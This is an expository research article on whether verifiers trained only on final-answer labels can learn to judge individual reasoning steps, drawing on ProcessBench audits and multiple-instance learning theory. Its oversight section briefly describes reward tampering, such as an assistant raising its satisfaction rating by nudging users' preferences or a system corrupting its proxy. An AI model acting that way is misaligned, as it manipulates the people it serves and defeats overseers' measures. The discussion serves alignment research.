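# Can process supervision be recovered from outcome labels alone?

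## The question and the terms it needs

Language models usually solve a math problem by writing out steps that lead to an answer. A verifier is a second model that scores such solutions. Developers use verifiers to pick the best of many sampled solutions, and to provide the reward when they train the first model by reinforcement learning. Outcome supervision trains a verifier on labels that record only whether each solution's final answer is right. Process supervision also uses people's judgments of the individual steps. Those judgments cost much more, so it matters whether a verifier trained only on final-answer labels still learns to judge the steps, or only learns features that happen to predict whether the answer is right.

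Take a short problem. A teacher buys 5 boxes of 12 pencils, gives 18 pencils away and shares the rest equally among 6 tables, each of which already had 3. How many pencils does each table have now? A model writes:

1. Five boxes hold 5 × 12 = 60 pencils.
2. After the teacher gives away 18, 60 − 18 = 42 remain.
3. Each table receives 42 ÷ 6 = 8 pencils.
4. Each table now has 8 + 3 = 11 pencils. Answer: 11.

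The third step is wrong. Forty-two divided by six is seven, and the right answer is 10.

A trace is a written solution like this one, divided into steps and ending in a final answer. A prefix is the problem together with the first *t* steps, and it is valid if it contains no error, regardless of what follows. The outcome label is one bit for the whole trace, 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is not. A step label (or process label) is a judgment of whether the prefix ending at that step is valid. In this example, the outcome label is 0 and the step labels are 1, 1, 0, 0.

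The outcome label shows only that something went wrong between the problem and the answer, while the step labels show that the error is at step 3. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) labels prefixes rather than isolated steps, because any extension of a flawed prefix is still flawed. (It sets aside traces in which the model catches and corrects its own mistake, which need separate treatment.) The step labels can therefore switch from 1 to 0 but never back. A four-step trace has only five possible sequences of step labels, because the first error falls at one of the four steps or nowhere.

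The two kinds of label can also conflict over the trace as a whole. If the model had made a second mistake and written 8 + 3 = 10, the outcome label would be 1 and the step labels would still be 1, 1, 0, 0.

### Training on outcomes and training on steps

Outcome-trained verifiers go back to *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, by Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2021), which used a new set of grade-school word problems called GSM8K. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem from a language model, marked each solution correct or incorrect by its final answer alone, and trained the verifier to predict that mark. They accepted that some solutions with flawed reasoning would reach the right answer and be marked correct. By default, the verifier predicts the solution's mark after every token (a word or fragment of a word), so the target is the same throughout the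 solution. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) make this prediction once per step and call the result an outcome-supervised reward model, usually shortened to outcome reward model, or ORM.

Write *o* for the outcome label and *f*(*t*) for the verifier's score on the prefix that ends at step *t*. The training loss for one trace is then

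−Σₜ [ *o* log *f*(*t*) + (1 − *o*) log(1 − *f*(*t*)) ],

with the same *o* in every term. On the pencil trace this pushes the scores of all four prefixes towards 0, including the two that are perfectly sound. That is less perverse than it looks. Other traces in the training data may begin with the same two steps and end at 10, and those push the score up. If 70 of 100 traces through a prefix end correctly, the score that minimises the loss on that prefix is 0.7. With enough data, then, the ideal ORM score is the success probability: the chance that the model which wrote the traces, continuing from this prefix, reaches the correct final answer.

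A process reward model, or PRM, scores each step. In its original form it learns from human step labels, so its target at step *t* is the validity of the prefix ending at that step. The name now covers any verifier that scores steps, including those trained on outcome labels alone. The standard example of the original form is the PRM in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). Human labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral, where neutral covered steps that were technically valid but misleading or unhelpful. The PRM learned to predict the mark after the last token of each step. To rank whole traces, the team multiplied the step scores, which gives the model's estimate of the probability that every step is correct. Pooling is any rule that combines step scores into one score for the trace.

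For the pencil trace, the training targets are as follows.

| Step | ORM | PRM, Uesato and colleagues | PRM, Lightman and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | none |

The last row differs because the two teams treated the steps after a mistake differently, though neither asked people to judge step 4 on its own. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators for the first step with a major mistake and labelled that step and all later ones incorrect. Lightman and colleagues stopped at the first negative step and did not train on any later steps.

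Marking only the first error avoids having to decide whether sound arithmetic on a false premise counts as correct. Step 4, for example, adds 8 and 3 correctly, but the 8 should be a 7. The convention also saves labour, since a person judging whether a whole solution is sound must look for its first mistake anyway. Lightman and colleagues had a third reason: they wanted a fair comparison with outcome supervision. Under this convention, the two kinds of supervision carry the same information on an error-free trace, and on a flawed one process supervision adds only the location of the first mistake.

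Human step labels mainly record whether a step is valid, but they also slightly reflect whether it helps reach the solution. Uesato and colleagues told their annotators to also count a step as a major mistake if the solver would have to undo it to reach the correct solution, so a true statement that leads to a dead end could count as a mistake. Lightman and colleagues let labellers mark a step negative for being unreasonable as well as for being incorrect. A verifier's agreement with human labels is therefore not purely a measure of how well it judges validity.

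Cobbe and colleagues suggested that having an outcome-trained verifier make a prediction at every token might encourage it to judge the reasoning throughout, whereas a single prediction at the end might encourage it to memorise the final answer. But they also suspected that the verifier often relies on "relatively coarse heuristics". Uesato and colleagues later reported that the scores from their outcome-supervised reward model (ORM) agreed better with human step labels than with the outcome labels it was trained on, though they cautioned that this might be specific to mathematics.

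### ProcessBench

Much of the later work reports results on *ProcessBench*, a test that Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built at Alibaba. It holds 3,400 traces by twelve open language models, and human annotators marked the earliest error in each trace or marked that there was none. Of these traces, 400 are on problems from GSM8K, and 1,000 each are on problems from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, which consist of competition and Olympiad problems. Three annotators with doctoral-level mathematics worked on each trace, and if they disagreed, up to two more joined until three gave the same answer. The team discarded traces on which no three agreed, about 30% in all. The remaining labels are probably good, but they cover only cases on which experts could agree.

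The verifier has to identify the first wrong step or report that the trace has no errors. A verifier that scores each step needs a cut-off to do this. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), for instance, takes the first step that scores below 0.5 as the first error. For some PRMs, Zheng and colleagues instead chose the cut-off that gave the best result on the GSM8K portion. The choice matters especially for ORMs. On a hard problem, a correct prefix may have a success probability of 0.2, and a cut-off of 0.5 would wrongly mark it as an error.

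The headline number is an F1 score, the harmonic mean of two accuracies, 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*). Here *a* is the share of flawed traces in which the verifier locates the first error exactly, and *b* is the share of error-free traces that it passes. On the pencil trace, a verifier that flags step 4 gets no credit, even though it has detected that the answer is wrong. A verifier that finds the first error in 40% of flawed traces and passes 90% of error-free ones has an F1 of 2 × 0.40 × 0.90 / 1.30 = 0.554, usually written 55.4, whereas the ordinary average would be 65. F1 is low when either accuracy is low, so a verifier that passes every trace, with *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, scores zero. Zheng and colleagues compute F1 separately for each of the four sets and use the plain average as the overall figure.

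### Four senses of "recovered"

Claims that process supervision can or cannot be recovered from outcome labels are often about different questions, because "recovered" can mean at least four things.

Step validity is *identifiable* if, under stated assumptions, the distribution of the observed data determines it uniquely. It is not identifiable if, for example, a sound habit of reasoning and a faulty one always appear in the same traces. Those traces fail, but we can't tell from any number of outcome labels which habit is responsible. Theorists of multiple instance learning, who study how to label the members of a group when only the group has a label, have worked on this kind of problem for decades.

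Validity is *learnable from a realistic amount of data* if a feasible number of traces would be enough to learn it. Suppose the two habits differ, but only in one trace in a million. Validity may then be identifiable in principle, but a training set of a hundred thousand traces would probably contain no case that distinguishes them.

Whether training actually finds validity depends on the loss, the model and the optimiser. Jia and colleagues point out that the last prefix of a trace contains the entire trace and is therefore enough by itself to determine the label, so a verifier could fit every training label while giving all earlier prefixes the same meaningless score. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, the true step labels are the only minimiser of one particular loss, but this doesn't show whether gradient descent on a large neural network reaches that minimum.

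Finally, whether the recovered scores are *good enough* depends on their intended use. To choose among sampled solutions, a verifier only has to rank whole traces, which it can do without locating their errors. A person checking a proof needs to know where the error is. Reinforcement learning is probably the hardest use, because the model being trained for high scores can learn to exploit flaws in the verifier that never show up in ordinary traces, so a verifier that is adequate for ranking solutions could be useless for training.

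### Why it matters for oversight

The most immediate reason is the cost of step labels. Lightman and colleagues collected 1,085,590 of them on 101,599 solutions and kept about 800,000 for training, in a data set called PRM800K. An outcome label only requires comparing the final answer with a known one. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) write in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* that human step annotation is still expensive and hard to scale. Longer traces make both problems worse. On tasks at or beyond expert difficulty, human evaluators may also need a model's help to find the errors, as Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) note in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*.

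Another reason is that nobody can check the outcomes of some tasks, or check them in time. Stuhlmüller and Byun made this case in a 2022 essay for the research organisation Ought. Their examples are long-range forecasting, policy and AI alignment research, where outcome data are expensive or impossible to gather. People sometimes trust that something will work without having seen similar things succeed. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying it. Stuhlmüller and Byun want AI systems that people can trust in the same way, by following and judging the steps the systems take.

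For this use, the recovered supervision must also work on problems that have no outcome labels, since those labels exist only where someone can check outcomes. A verifier for forecasts about the 2050s would have to learn from problems with known answers and then judge the steps in problems without them. It might manage that if it had learned to judge reasoning, but little would transfer if it had instead learned what a correct final answer looks like in school mathematics.

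Rewarding outcomes may also reward tampering with the measure. Outcome-based training relies on proxies that, according to Ought, do not fully separate things that seem good from things that are good. For a capable enough system, corrupting the proxy may be easier than doing the task. Uesato and colleagues give the example of an assistant rewarded for its users' total satisfaction, which could raise its score by nudging users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users instead rate each action by itself, a later shift in their preferences does not change the reward for the action that caused it, so training does not favour such actions. Developers could also penalise tampering, but only when they detect it. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that mathematics is a mild test of this problem, because a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, whereas manipulating a user may well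 improve the rating.

Some people doubt that supervising steps makes a system much safer. The essay *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* objects that the system may be running processes other than the written steps, and describes the assumption that it won't be as a hope, not a plan. Its author accepts that the approach can stop training from reinforcing one kind of power-seeking, but thinks it does little about a system that has already acquired the wrong goals. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that training directly on the written reasoning might make it a less faithful account of how a model reaches its decisions, though it allows that such supervision could also make models reason more safely and extend oversight to tasks that are hard to evaluate. These objections apply to human step labels too, so recovering process supervision perfectly from outcome labels would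 not answer them.

One objection to recovery draws on *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), which proposes training agents on an overseer's advance judgment of each step and requires that this judgment not depend on what the step actually led to. That excludes several popular ways of producing step rewards automatically, including methods that score a step by how often continuations from it succeed. The tampering argument therefore needs a step score that is independent of consequences, which validity is by definition and success probability is not. If outcome training yields a verifier that estimates success probability, its scores arrive one step at a time and look like process supervision, but a model trained against them is still rewarded for any step that makes a favourable outcome label more likely, including a step that helps to corrupt the label.

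## What a final-answer label says about a single step

An ideal outcome-trained verifier scores each prefix by its success probability, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose that *n* training traces begin with the prefix *x* and that *k* of them end in the correct answer. If the verifier gives *x* the score *v*, its squared error over those traces is

*k*(1 − *v*)² + (*n* − *k*)*v*².

The derivative of the squared error with respect to *v* is 2(*nv* − *k*), which is zero at *v* = *k*/*n*. The logarithmic loss has its minimum at the same point. With enough traces, *k*/*n* approaches the success probability of *x* under the model that generated them. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Gao and Wang, 2023) derives this result for squared error, and *AutoPSV* (Lu, Dou and colleagues, 2024) states it as a theorem about its own verifier.

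An error in *x* lowers the score only to the extent that it makes a correct answer less likely, because the calculation doesn't directly measure whether the steps are sound.

The calculation also assumes that many traces share each prefix. In practice, a prefix of more than a few steps may occur in only one training trace, so *n* is 1 and *k*/*n* is that trace's label. The verifier then has to combine evidence from similar prefixes, and which prefixes it treats as similar depends on the network and its training. The theorem therefore describes the target of training, which a real verifier may not reach.

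In reinforcement learning, the value of a given point is the expected future reward from there, so when the only reward is for a correct final answer, the value of a prefix is its success probability. Yu and colleagues see this as an advantage because they wanted a score for deciding which partial solutions to continue, and the chance of reaching the answer is more useful for that than the soundness of the work so far. They tested their method on puzzles including the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. With the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4, the step 3 − 2 = 1 is correct arithmetic, but it leaves 1, 1 and 4, which cannot make 24. A validity check would pass that step, while a good estimate of success probability would be zero. With their outcome-trained verifier guiding the search, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 78.7% of the puzzles, against 11% when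 it simply wrote its most probable solution.

### Success probability is not validity

Suppose a model has made a valid start on a very hard problem and finishes correctly from there 30% of the time. On another problem it has made a mistake, but it often notices and fixes it, so it finishes correctly 40% of the time. Any cut-off on success probability that accepts the valid partial solution will also accept the flawed one.

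| Model that continues | Valid prefix, hard problem | Flawed prefix, easy repair | Cut-offs that separate them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 30% | 40% | none |
| Stronger model | 90% | 60% | any between 60% and 90% |
| Model that repairs almost every slip | 99% | 99% | none |

The prefixes and their validity are the same in every row. With the stronger model, a cut-off of 75% classifies both prefixes correctly, so a verifier could appear to judge steps well on one model's traces and poorly on another's. Zheng and colleagues object to step labels based on success rates because these labels depend heavily on the model that generates the solutions. Using a stronger model does not reliably help either, because a model that repairs nearly every error succeeds from flawed and valid prefixes alike, and its outcome labels then carry almost no information about which prefixes are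 valid.

Part of the problem in the first row comes from comparing a hard problem with an easier one. Lu and colleagues avoid this by looking at how the score changes within a trace. They divide the change from one step to the next by the earlier score, and mark a step as wrong if the result is below a threshold such as −0.5. If an error on a hard problem lowers the success probability from 0.30 to 0.03, the relative change is −0.9, so the step is marked as wrong. In a test on calculation errors, where the two sides of an equation are unequal (as in 42 ÷ 6 = 8), the method reached an F1 of 0.88. But it would still miss an error that only lowers the success probability from 0.5 to 0.4, and it would wrongly flag a true but unhelpful step that lowers it from 0.6 to 0.2.

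The difference also affects how step scores should be combined into one score for a solution. Multiplying them makes sense if each score is the probability that a step is correct. But if each score is the probability of reaching the right answer from that step, a flawless solution to a hard problem might score 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, and the product is only 0.12. The last score already reflects all the earlier steps. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, found that for verifiers trained on estimated success rates, the last score picked better solutions than the product or the minimum did. For verifiers trained on human step labels or on a language model's judgments of the steps, the reverse was true. However, the last step usually contains the answer, so ranking solutions by its score mostly uses the verifier as an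 answer checker.

The term "process reward model" does not always refer to the same quantity. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan et al., 2026) points out that some papers define it as an estimator of eventual success and others as a check on whether steps are correct.

### When success probability settles validity

Outcome labels determine whether a prefix is valid if no flawed prefix ever leads to the correct answer and every valid prefix sometimes does. A prefix is then valid exactly when its probability of leading to the correct answer is above zero.

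A cut-off on success rate can also separate flawed prefixes from valid ones when flawed prefixes sometimes succeed. If flawed prefixes succeed at most 10% of the time and valid ones at least 20%, any cut-off between the two works, but whoever sets it needs some way to find the gap. A cut-off at zero avoids that problem, but it can need a lot of data. A valid prefix that succeeds 1% of the time has a 37% chance of producing no correct answer in 100 traces, and would then look exactly like a flawed one. Still, zero seems to work well in practice. Zhang and colleagues estimated success rates from eight sampled continuations per step and got the best results by marking a step wrong only if all eight failed.

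In the Game of 24, a valid step can make the goal unreachable, so sound work can have no chance of success. More often, the problem is probably just too hard for the model. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes an experiment that sampled new continuations from the last valid part of failed traces. Some of these prefixes led to a correct answer, while others kept failing. Developers can make such failures less common by sampling from a stronger model or dropping problems that the model never solves. Errors that turn out not to be fatal are harder to address.

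*Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) examines traces in which a small Qwen model failed on problems from the 2026 AIME, a US mathematics competition. It cuts each trace at ten evenly spaced points and samples 16 continuations from each cut. In the traces it displays, the success rate is high at early cuts, then drops sharply and stays low. This is roughly what one would expect if a single error made the rest of the solution fail. But the drop need not coincide with the first error, and failed traces over-represent errors that the model could not repair. Testing whether errors are fatal also requires looking at traces that succeeded.

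### How often correct answers rest on faulty steps

The ProcessBench annotations provide such a test because half of the traces in each subset have a correct final answer. The last column of the table is computed from the published counts.

| Subset | Correct-answer traces with an error | Flawed traces that end correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 7 of 200 (3.5%) | 7 of 207 (3.4%) |
| MATH | 94 of 500 (18.8%) | 94 of 594 (15.8%) |
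| OlympiadBench | 161 of 500 (32.2%) | 161 of 661 (24.4%) |
| Omni-MATH | 259 of 500 (51.8%) | 259 of 759 (34.1%) |

Zheng and colleagues report the middle column, which shows how often a trace with a positive outcome label contains a flawed step. The last column shows the share of flawed traces that end correctly, which bears more directly on whether errors are fatal. Each flawed trace has exactly one prefix that ends at its first error, so this share is the average success probability of those prefixes, and it would be zero if errors were fatal.

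The Omni-MATH figure of 34.1% is inflated, though, because the team chose equal numbers of right and wrong answers. A model that solves only 30% of these problems produces many more wrong answers than right ones, and nearly all the wrong ones contain an error somewhere in the trace. If 51.8% of its right answers also came from flawed traces, about 18% of all its flawed traces would reach the right answer. That is still far from zero, and on some hard problems it may be higher than the chance that a valid prefix leads to the right answer.

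Every audit that compares levels of difficulty finds that flawed reasoning behind correct answers is more common on harder problems. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) reported a manual check of a 62-billion-parameter model's correct answers on MATH. The reasoning was incomplete or incorrect in about 8% of them overall, but in 30% at the hardest of the five levels. Zhang and colleagues had people annotate correct answers from a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, and flawed reasoning became more common from GSM8K to the harder Omni-MATH. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend for a 72-billion-parameter model.

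Larger models were not always less likely to reach correct answers through flawed reasoning. On AIME problems, Wang and colleagues found a lower rate of such answers in a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters than in a general-purpose model with 70 billion. They attribute this mainly to the larger model's skipped steps and logical errors. The meaning of an outcome label therefore also depends on which model wrote the trace.

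More recent models still reach correct answers through flawed reasoning. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) collected 237 solutions to very hard physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 solutions with a correct answer, 24 (15.6%) contained an error. The sample was not balanced between right and wrong answers, so the share of flawed solutions that end correctly, 24 of 107 or 22%, needs no adjustment.

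These labels are less certain than the counts suggest. Yeadon and colleagues combined physicists' annotations with a separate set from two language models, and the two sets agreed on whether a trace contained an error only 79% of the time. The lead author had to settle the label for 16 of the 24 correct answers whose traces were marked as flawed. False claims made while exploring an approach that was later dropped also counted as errors, so some of the errors in those 24 traces may have had little to do with the answer.

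*The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) had people grade the proofs that accompanied correct final answers. OpenAI's o3 gave a valid proof for only 59.5% of its correct answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini did considerably better, but all three models had similar final-answer accuracy, so outcome labels would have rated them about equally.

The rates from different audits are not directly comparable, because the audits define errors differently. Zheng and colleagues treat a missing justification as an error if it affects the solution's validity. Wang and colleagues count skipped steps but let annotators ignore minor errors that do not affect the answer. Yeadon and colleagues do not count an omitted proof unless it leads to a false step. I put more weight on the trend with difficulty, which appears under several definitions, than on any single percentage.

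### Some of these successes are not luck

Much of the flawed reasoning that reaches a right answer does so more systematically than by chance, as Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) show in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*. If it were only chance, flawed prefixes would have low success probabilities, and a large training set would average out the occasional misleading label. The paper classifies 131 lapses behind correct answers from a 4-billion-parameter model. In 22 cases, an unsound method gave the right answer through a numerical coincidence, as when someone cancels the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4. In another 15, the error could not affect the answer, as when the model finds *x* = −5 instead of 5 but the question asks for |*x*|.

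More than half of the lapses (73 of 131) were gaps in rigour. The model generalised from a few cases, divided without checking for zero, or assumed without proof that the largest triangle was equilateral. In each case, the assumption was true for that problem. A solver that always assumes the symmetric case in maximisation problems will often be right, so outcome labels will reward the habit, and more labels from similar problems will reinforce it. The verifier can learn that the assumption needs a proof only from problems in which the assumption is false.

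The remaining 21 cases are the "miracle steps" of the title, where a confused derivation suddenly arrives at the right expression. Mang and colleagues suspected that the model already had access to the answer, so they made it answer without written reasoning and looked at its 64 most likely answers. The correct one was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of problems with other kinds of lapse. They think memorisation from pretraining contributed, but acknowledge that the evidence is only correlational. If a model does already have access to the answer, its chance of success barely depends on the steps it has written, so the outcome label provides almost no evidence about any of them.

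Larger models made such mistakes too. On 32 questions that the small model had only ever solved by unsound reasoning, the reasoning was faulty in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers and in 12 of o4-mini's 25. Because of how the team selected these questions, the rates don't measure how common such mistakes are in general.

### Traces that correct themselves

A solution that contains an error can also still reach the right answer if the model corrects the error later. Suppose the pencil trace goes wrong at step 3, with 42 ÷ 6 = 8, but step 4 reads "Check: 6 × 8 = 48, so each table receives 7, not 8" and step 5 adds 3 to get 10. The final answer is correct, so the outcome label is 1. Training then raises the score of the prefix ending at step 3, even though that prefix contains an arithmetic error. If the model corrects this kind of error nine times in ten, the ideal score for the prefix is about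 0.9.

Some models recover from errors far more often than others. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), researchers planted errors in models' reasoning and let them continue. Success rates fell by an average of 78.1 percentage points for models with fewer than 30 billion parameters and 41.7 points for larger ones. Those averages exclude DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, the only model tested whose performance did not drop meaningfully. As models become better at recovering, outcome labels from their traces become worse evidence about individual steps.

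Developers may even train models specifically to recover from errors. The method in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) makes a model practise from the beginnings of failed solutions, so that it learns to recover from misleading early reasoning. Where this works, a flawed prefix becomes more likely to lead to a correct answer even though its reasoning is still flawed.

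Not all apparent self-correction has this effect. *First Try Matters* (2025) separates the reasoning before a model's first candidate answer from the reflection after it, and its results challenge the common belief that models correct themselves mainly through this reflection. Models may still repair errors before the first candidate answer, as in the pencil example. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) tracks a small reasoning model's success rate before and after its corrections in traces that end correctly. Most corrections change the rate only slightly, some lower it, and a few raise it sharply. A passage that looks like a repair is therefore weak evidence of an important earlier error.

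Self-correction also makes it harder to decide which step labels are right. Any extension of a flawed prefix counts as flawed, even if it repairs the mistake. This rule fits the pencil example poorly, because steps 4 and 5 are sound and a teacher would probably accept the solution. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) proposes labels that distinguish steps built on an earlier mistake from the point where the model stops relying on it. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) addresses the misleading successes instead. If a continuation reaches the right answer only by revising an earlier step, the method no longer counts that success in the step's favour.

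Both methods use a language model to label steps as wrong or as corrected by a later step. These labels may well be better, but part of the information in them comes from the language model rather than from the outcome labels.

### Why mathematics is a favourable case

Despite these exceptions, an error is more likely to make the final answer wrong in mathematics than in most subjects. The answer to an AIME problem is an integer from 0 to 999, and Olympiad answers include functions, intervals and algebraic expressions, so a random mistake rarely leads to the right one. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a blind guess after bad reasoning is right a quarter of the time. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) models the chance of a correct choice after faulty reasoning as a mixture of random guessing and systematic bias toward particular options. Adding wrong options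 reduces the contribution from guessing, but it does not necessarily remove a bias that favours the right option.

Direct comparisons between subjects are scarcer and less reliable. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) automatically scores the reasoning of three small models and finds flaws behind 67.9% of correct answers on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, and 55.4% on GSM8K. That difference is in the expected direction, but the figure for ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, is 51.4%, lower than for GSM8K even though guessing is easier. The GSM8K figure is also about sixteen times the 3.5% that human experts found in ProcessBench. The models differ, but a gap that large suggests the automatic score counts many things a mathematician would not call an error.

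The argument from the number of possible answers is more convincing than these measurements, and it applies to some of the tasks for which people most want process supervision. A forecast about whether a treaty will pass has only two possible outcomes. Worthless reasoning followed by a coin toss gets a positive outcome label half the time, and nobody can add more wrong options to the question.

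## Theory: multiple instance learning

An outcome label describes a whole trace, but validity is a property of its parts. *Multi-Instance Learning with Any Hypothesis Class* (Sabato and Tishby, 2011) traces the study of multiple instance learning to drug design, where a similar mismatch arises. A molecule can take many shapes, and it binds to a target if at least one of them fits. Laboratory tests can measure whether the molecule binds, but not which shape was responsible. The molecule is called a bag, and its shapes are called instances. A learner sees the instances in each bag and the bag's label, but not the labels of its instances. Under the standard assumption, one positive instance is enough to make the whole bag positive, and a bag with none is negative.

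To apply this to traces, we count errors as positive, so a label of 1 now means an error, whereas in the outcome and step labels above it meant correct. A trace with a wrong answer is then a positive bag, and a trace with a right answer is a negative one. Jia and colleagues use the prefixes as the instances, so an instance is positive if the prefix contains an error. The pencil trace is a bag of four prefixes with labels 0, 0, 1 and 1, and the bag's label is the largest of these, 1.

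The standard assumption holds for traces if every trace with a wrong answer contains an error and no trace with a right answer does. Right answers reached through flawed steps violate the second condition. For traces in which the model corrects itself, Jia and colleagues suggest restoring the assumption by representing the reasoning at each point as a graph of the claims still in use, deleting whatever the model has retracted, and judging only what remains. They present this as a conceptual extension, and it would require a way to recognise retractions.

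### Labels that cannot separate two steps

A learner can label every bag correctly and still mislabel instances. Doran and Ray (2016), in *Multiple-Instance Learning from Distributions*, illustrate this with images labelled by whether they contain a spoon. If forks appear in exactly the images that contain spoons, a classifier that responds only to forks labels every image correctly, although it has learned the wrong object. Sabato and Tishby give a simpler case, in which every bag contains both a positive and a negative instance. Every bag is therefore positive, and the labels carry no information about which instances are positive.

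The same can happen in mathematics. A model might convert angles to radians only when it is about to use a wrong formula for the area of a sector. The conversion is valid, but every trace that contains it fails. One verifier might flag every prefix from the conversion onward, and another only those from the formula onward. Step validity is therefore not identifiable, because both verifiers predict the same label for every trace and no number of outcome labels can show which is right.

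Prefixes always overlap in this way, but asymmetrically. A trace that contains the first seven steps must also contain the first six, whereas a trace can share the first six and then continue differently. If step 7 is the error, the evidence that the first six steps are valid comes from traces that branch off after step 6 and reach the right answer. These traces correspond to the images with a fork and no spoon. If no trace from a valid prefix ever succeeds, that evidence is missing, and outcome labels cannot distinguish the prefix from a flawed one.

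Accuracy does carry over from instances to bags. Doran and Ray prove that if a classifier mislabels a fraction *e* of instances and bags have at most *m* members, labelling each bag by its highest instance label mislabels at most a fraction *me* of bags. In their setting, a 1% error rate on instances means at most a 10% error rate on bags of ten. The spoon example shows that no similar bound holds from bags to instances. A verifier's high accuracy at telling right answers from wrong ones is therefore weak evidence that it can locate errors.

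### Independent instances

The problem disappears if the instances in each bag are independent draws from one population. Let *k* be the number of instances in a bag, η(*x*) the probability that an instance with features *x* is positive, and *p* the average of η over the population. The probability η(*x*) can lie strictly between 0 and 1 if the features do not determine the label.

Now consider a bag that contains *x*. The bag is negative only if *x* is negative, which has probability 1 − η(*x*), and the other *k* − 1 instances are negative too. Each of those is negative with probability 1 − *p*, independently of *x* and of one another. Multiplying gives

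P(negative bag | *x*) = (1 − η(*x*))(1 − *p*)^(*k*−1).

The second factor is the same for every *x*. With *p* = 0.1 and *k* = 5, it is 0.9⁴, or about 0.656. An instance that is certainly negative appears in a negative bag 65.6% of the time, one with an even chance of being positive does so 32.8% of the time, and one that is certainly positive never does. Ranking instances by how often their bags are negative therefore gives the same order as ranking them by how likely they are to be negative themselves.

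A learner with unlimited data could also compute the common factor from the bag labels. The overall share of negative bags is (1 − *p*)^*k*, here 0.590, and its fifth root is 0.9, so *p* is 0.1. The learner could then divide by the common factor and recover η(*x*) exactly.

This calculation underlies the best-known positive result in the field. Blum and Kalai (1998), in *A Note on Learning from Multiple-Instance Examples*, reduced learning from such bags to learning from individual examples with one-sided noise. If a learner takes one instance from each bag and gives it the bag's label, positive instances always have the right label, while negative ones have the wrong label at a constant rate, 34.4% in the example. The learner can therefore learn from bags any class of concepts that it can learn despite this kind of noise. This condition is mild. Diochnos, Sloan and Turán (2012) note that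 every problem known to be efficiently learnable from clean examples is also known to be efficiently learnable with one-sided noise, although nobody had proved that this must be so.

The method is inefficient when bags are large. With *p* still at 0.1 but 50 instances per bag, only 0.6% of negative instances appear in negative bags, so almost all negative instances are labeled wrongly.

Developers also train an ORM by giving each instance its bag's label, but the instances are prefixes of a trace, which are not independent draws. Suppose errors are always fatal and each new step has a 10% chance of introducing one. In a ten-step trace, a valid one-step prefix then has a 39% chance of success (0.9⁹), while a valid nine-step prefix has a 90% chance. The factor that was constant for independent instances now depends on how much work remains, and in real data also on the problem, so it no longer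 cancels.

### Dependent instances

Without independence, the general results are much less encouraging. Sabato and Tishby recount a result by Auer, Long and Srinivasan about a simple kind of concept, in which an instance is positive if each of its measurements lies between two limits, so the positive instances fill a rectangular box. If instances within a bag can depend on one another in any way, an algorithm that always found such a box in time polynomial in the bag size and the number of measurements could also learn logical formulas of the form "(A and B) or (C and not D)". That is possible only if two classes of computational problems, RP and NP, are equal, which most computer scientists think is false.

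This result concerns worst-case computing time. Doran and Ray looked at what makes the worst case hard. In the construction, each bag stands for one assignment of true and false to the variables and has one instance for each bracketed clause. An instance is positive if the assignment satisfies its clause. When an assignment satisfies one clause but not another, the instance for the unsatisfied clause is negative, but it occurs only in that one positive bag, so it never appears without a positive instance.

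They therefore also require every negative instance to appear in a negative bag with probability at least γ, for some γ greater than zero. Independent instances satisfy this condition with γ = (1 − *p*)^(*k*−1), but it also allows many kinds of dependence. For traces whose errors are always fatal, it means that every valid prefix has a success probability of at least γ.

Under this condition, Doran and Ray prove that a learner can recover the instance labels. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of examples it needs grows as *V*/(*e*γ), where *e* is the error rate the user will tolerate and *V* is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the class of candidate classifiers is. The learner therefore needs at least ten times as many examples if the lowest success probability of valid prefixes falls from 10% to 1%.

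Their proof relies on a strategy that, applied to traces, would choose a classifier that never flags a prefix from a correct trace and, within that limit, flags as many prefixes from wrong traces as it can. A classifier free to treat every prefix separately would flag all prefixes that occur only in wrong traces, including the valid ones. The strategy therefore works only if the class of classifiers is restricted enough that leaving some valid prefixes unflagged forces the classifier to leave similar ones unflagged. It is also fragile, because if even one flawed trace reached a correct answer, the classifier would have to accept that trace's flawed steps.

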